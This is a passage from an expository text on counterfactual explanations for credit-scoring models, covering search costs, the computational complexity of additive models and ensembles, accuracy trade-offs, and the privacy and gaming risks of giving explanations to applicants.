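Suppose the lender refuses 10,000 people a day. For each of them, it tests whether changing any single feature would lead to approval. It then tests pairs of features for those still without an answer, and then triples. Anyone still without an answer gets a set of changes based on a past approval, with the unnecessary changes removed. The lender must label this "a change that would suffice", not "the least you must change", because it has shown only that at least four features must change.

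The load depends on how many people drop out at each stage. If single changes are enough for 40%, pairs for another 30% and triples for another 20%, a network that handles a million runs a second needs about two and a half hours:

| Step | Applicants | Runs for each | Total runs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| single features | 10,000 | 270 | 2.7 million | 3 seconds |
| pairs | 6,000 | 35,235 | 211 million | 3.5 minutes |
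| triples | 3,000 | 2,959,740 | 8.9 billion | 2.5 hours |
| trimmed past approval | 1,000 | up to 465 | up to 465,000 | under a second |

Even if everyone needed all three searches, the work would take 8.3 hours. The single-feature tests should include age, postcode and anything else the applicant can't change, since people may want to dispute the use of these features. The searches for pairs and triples mainly provide advice, so they can leave such features out. With ten features fixed, the search for triples takes 42 minutes, but more people will probably get the fallback.

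A million runs a second is realistic for a small network but not for the most accurate systems. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, a benchmark of models for data tables, report prediction times per 1,000 cases of 0.08 seconds for CatBoost, a boosted-tree model, and 10.26 seconds for an ensemble of RealMLP neural networks. Both ran on ordinary eight-core machines. That is about 12,500 and 97 runs a second. At an illustrative price of 40 cents per machine-hour, one day's refusals would cost:

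| Model | Single features | Singles and pairs | Up to triples | Cost per refusal, up to triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 4 minutes | 5 hours | 8 days | 0.8 cents |
| RealMLP ensemble | 8 hours | 25 days | 3 years | $1.04 |

The lender can divide this computing time among many machines, but the ensemble would need over a thousand running all day. The lender could instead test single features for everyone and test pairs and triples only for people who ask. If one in 20 asks, the ensemble's daily bill for pairs and triples falls from about $10,400 to about $520.

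The assumption that each feature has ten values matters as much as the speed. With 20 values per feature, there are more than nine times as many triples to try.

### Choosing a model that is easier to query

Instead of buying more machines, the lender could choose a different kind of model. An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

score = β₀ + β₁·f₁(x₁) + … + βₙ·fₙ(xₙ), with approval at 0 or above

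Many people regard such models as interpretable because they can plot each curve and read it. The curve for loan length might peak at four years, a shape that a linear model can't express.

Suppose an applicant is 5 points short. Changing the loan length to its best value would gain her 3 points, savings 2, the payment record 2 and a guarantor 1. No single change is enough, but the two largest gains add up to 5, so the minimum is two changes. As with linear models, sorting the gains finds the minimum however many features have to change. With 30 features that each take ten values, the lender looks up 300 values on the curves for each applicant. The day's refusals take 3 million look-ups instead of 9 billion runs of the network, and no applicant needs the fallback.

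Relevance is harder to decide, even here. The guarantor is relevant if the other features can bring the applicant to exactly one point short, so that the guarantor's single point makes up the difference. Savings and the payment record do this, since 2 + 2 = 4. In general, the lender has to find gains whose total falls within a given range, which is a version of the subset sum problem. If the gains are whole numbers of moderate size, the lender can do this quickly by listing the reachable totals. With an additive model that uses rounded points, the lender can therefore answer the one question in the table that generally can't be answered for a network.

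#### Where additive models are still hard

The sorting method needs the highest point of each curve. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, show that finding it can be the whole difficulty. They compare smooth curves made of joined polynomials with two popular alternatives, neural additive models, which use a small network for each feature, and explainable boosting machines (EBMs), which use boosted trees. For the smallest change they prove:

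| Values a feature can take | Smooth curves | Networks or boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| a short fixed list | in P | in P |
| whole numbers in a very wide range | in P | NP-complete |
| any number | in P | NP-complete |

A single number with many digits can encode the answers to many yes/no questions, so questions about a network that reads only this number can still be hard to answer. Rounding the number removes this difficulty. If the lender records income in steps of £1,000 up to £100,000, it can check about a hundred values and find the highest. The paper recommends rounding and notes that many software packages for additive models already group values this way.

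Rounding doesn't help an auditor prove that the postcode never decides a case, because that question is coNP-complete for additive models even when every feature has only a few possible values. If the postcode curve is flat, the proof is immediate. But if the postcode can add one point, the auditor has to show that no combination of the other features leaves somebody exactly one point short of the threshold. Removing the postcode from the model is usually simpler, although other features may still act as proxies for it.

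The results also cover only models without interactions, and many additive models in use contain terms for pairs of features. Bassan and colleagues leave these models to future work, but the vertex-cover network described earlier shows that pair terms can make finding the smallest change NP-hard. Each of its units reads just two yes/no features, and the network adds up the units' outputs, so it is an additive model with pair terms. A lender that wants the fast method can switch the pair terms off, or limit them to a handful of features and try every combination of those.

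#### Fewer trees, and no pairs of linear models

Ensembles of simple models are the other obvious candidates. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) show that shrinking the individual models doesn't help, because finding the smallest change that alters the decision remains NP-complete even when each model has a constant size. Using fewer models helps for trees but not for linear models.

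For a model made of several trees, the lender can extend the earlier method of pairing paths from two trees by taking one leaf from each tree and trying every combination that leads to approval. Three trees with 50 leaves each have 125,000 combinations, while a hundred trees with eight leaves each have more than 10^90. The paper therefore advises using a few deep trees rather than many shallow ones where explanations matter.

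Combining just two linear models is enough to make the problem hard. If the lender approves only when both models do, the second model can serve as the linear plausibility check in the earlier subset sum example. Each model alone is about as transparent as a model can be, and the hardness comes entirely from combining them. As with plausibility, the hardness disappears if the weights are whole numbers of moderate size.

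An ensemble of neural networks can be rewritten as one large network, so combining networks doesn't move the problem into a higher complexity class. But it makes every run slower, as the times for RealMLP show.

#### How much accuracy the lender would lose

*TabArena* ranks models by Elo rating, a system borrowed from chess in which a lead of 400 points means ten expected wins for every loss. A win here means a better score on a dataset. The version of the leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, includes 38 classification datasets:

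| Model | Elo rating | Expected share of wins against the EBM |
|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2, pretrained on other tables | 1,929 | 97% |
| RealMLP ensemble | 1,464 | 72% |
| EBM, tuned and combined | 1,302 | – |
| linear model, tuned and combined | 1,070 | 21% |

The EBM does worse than the neural network on most datasets but better on more than a quarter, and it is well ahead of the linear model. It is much further behind the newest pretrained models than behind the neural network. The EBM in this table combines several tuned versions, so it may be harder to interpret than a single one.

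Elo ratings measure how often a model wins, but not by how much. One measure of the margin is AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for its best model and 0.900 for a smooth additive model, so the additive model would misorder about 17 more pairs in every 1,000. Whether that difference is acceptable depends on how much a misjudged loan costs.

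The same paper argues for keeping the accurate model and adding explanations, because this loses little of what the additive model would have shown. That holds for the general picture of how each feature affects the score, but that picture doesn't help the lender prove to one applicant that no smaller change would have worked.

General rankings are also a poor guide to which model will work best on a particular lender's data. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best at predicting numbers, but no stable ranking emerged for classification. The lender therefore has to train both kinds of model on its own records and compare them.

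If the additive model comes within a few pairs per thousand, the lender should probably use it. If it falls well behind, the case for switching is weaker, because the earlier workload figures show that finding exact answers with up to three changes costs less than a cent per refusal on a fast model. The additive model would then be useful for applicants who need four or more changes and for questions about relevance.

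### Whether to use a model that can't be explained exactly

Artelt and colleagues ask whether it is acceptable to use a model when some explanation of its decisions is infeasible to compute. They answer that it depends on the application. The model can still be used if a reasonably good explanation is enough, but some kinds of model are ruled out if people need the exact smallest change that would alter the decision.

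They lean towards the relaxed approach themselves. Since so many explanations are hard to compute and even to approximate, they suggest looking for a counterfactual with reasonable properties instead of the best one. They point out that existing heuristics often stop at a local optimum, yet people often find the results useful. They add that anyone who relies on heuristics must check carefully whether these meet the requirements of industry and regulators.

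Günther and colleagues list several papers that advise against explaining opaque models after the fact in high-stakes settings. In the best known, from 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that institutions should use models that are interpretable from the start. Additive models are among the usual candidates. The results above qualify this advice, since a readable model can still be hard to query.

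There is a strong case for good-enough answers when the applicant wants advice, since the user studies have not shown that people gain anything from an exact minimum. An applicant who is told that three changes would suffice, when two would have, may waste some effort. But the three changes would still work, and the lender has told her that fewer might be enough.

Heuristic search gives much weaker support when an institution wants to say that something is impossible. Suppose a benefits office tells a claimant that nothing she can change would make her eligible. If the search missed a change that would, she may stop trying and lose the money for good. That statement needs a proof, as does a claim that race never affected any decision. Without a proof, the office should say only that its search found nothing. An office that regularly has to give such answers has good reason to choose a monotonic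 model, because a single run then settles the claimant's question.

Before adopting a model, an institution can check whether it meets its needs by writing down the statements it must be able to make and running the searches on a random sample of past refusals. If 900 out of 1,000 get a proven smallest change within the time allowed, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 88% to 92%. For the other tenth, the institution could pass the cases to a member of staff, spend more on computing, or accept a weaker statement. If none of these is acceptable, it shouldn't use the model for that decision.

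### What the answers give away

Another drawback of explanations is that they can reveal the model's decision rule. For the lender that scores income and savings, the applicant with an income of £20,000 and savings of £10,000 has her nearest approval, by straight-line distance, at £22,000 and £14,000. Anyone who knows that the model is linear and that the lender reports the exact nearest point can work out the whole rule from these figures. The suggested rise in savings is twice the rise in income, so savings have twice the weight. The suggested point lies exactly on the threshold, so the lender approves whenever income plus twice savings is at least £50,000.

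One explanation is enough here because the threshold is a straight line. On a ReLU network, the same answer reveals only one flat piece of the boundary, so a competitor would need many more explanations. Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues showed in 2020 that an attacker can train close copies of a model from its counterfactuals. A yes-or-no answer about one named fact reveals far less than an exact counterfactual, and so does a target the lender has rounded up. Rounding also protects the applicant from falling just short, provided the lender reruns the model on the rounded figures.

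Explanations can also leak training data. If the lender hands over a past approval unchanged, it discloses another person's loan application. Trimming removes most of the details, but an unusual income or occupation may still identify the person. The lender can require that at least ten approved applicants share each value it copies, or move the values towards the threshold so they no longer match anyone's file.

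A counterfactual can compromise privacy even when it contains no real values. Martin Pawelczyk, Himabindu Lakkaraju and Seth Neel showed in 2022 that the distance between a person's data and the counterfactual can help an attacker guess whether that person was in the training data, because models tend to place people they were trained on further from the decision boundary. Adding random noise to the answers reduces this risk, but a person who meets a noisy target may still be rejected.

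Simpler precautions limit most of these attacks. The lender can verify applicants' identities before explaining decisions, give the same answer each time someone asks about the same decision, and watch for batches of nearly identical applications. None of these precautions stops real applicants from pooling their answers.

Applicants can also follow advice without becoming more likely to repay. If the lender recommends savings of £14,000, someone could borrow the money from a relative for a day, get the network's approval and return the money. The lender can ask for the average balance over six months instead, and check documents for anything else that is easy to fake. If a feature predicts repayment only as long as nobody tries to change it, publishing it as advice will make the model less accurate.

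This risk is lower in disputes. When A asks whether a wrong payment record decided the case, the lender can verify the correct record, so A gains nothing by inventing one.

A lender might also choose its advice with people's reactions in mind, recommending changes that make them better borrowers. Stratis Tsirtsis and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez showed in 2020 that finding the best set of counterfactuals to give out is NP-hard, but that a simple method that adds one at a time comes within a guaranteed factor of the best result. However, the best set is the one that most benefits the lender, which could use the same method to withhold embarrassing counterfactuals. Applicants have some protection if the lender must also test any fact they name, regardless of the advice it gives.
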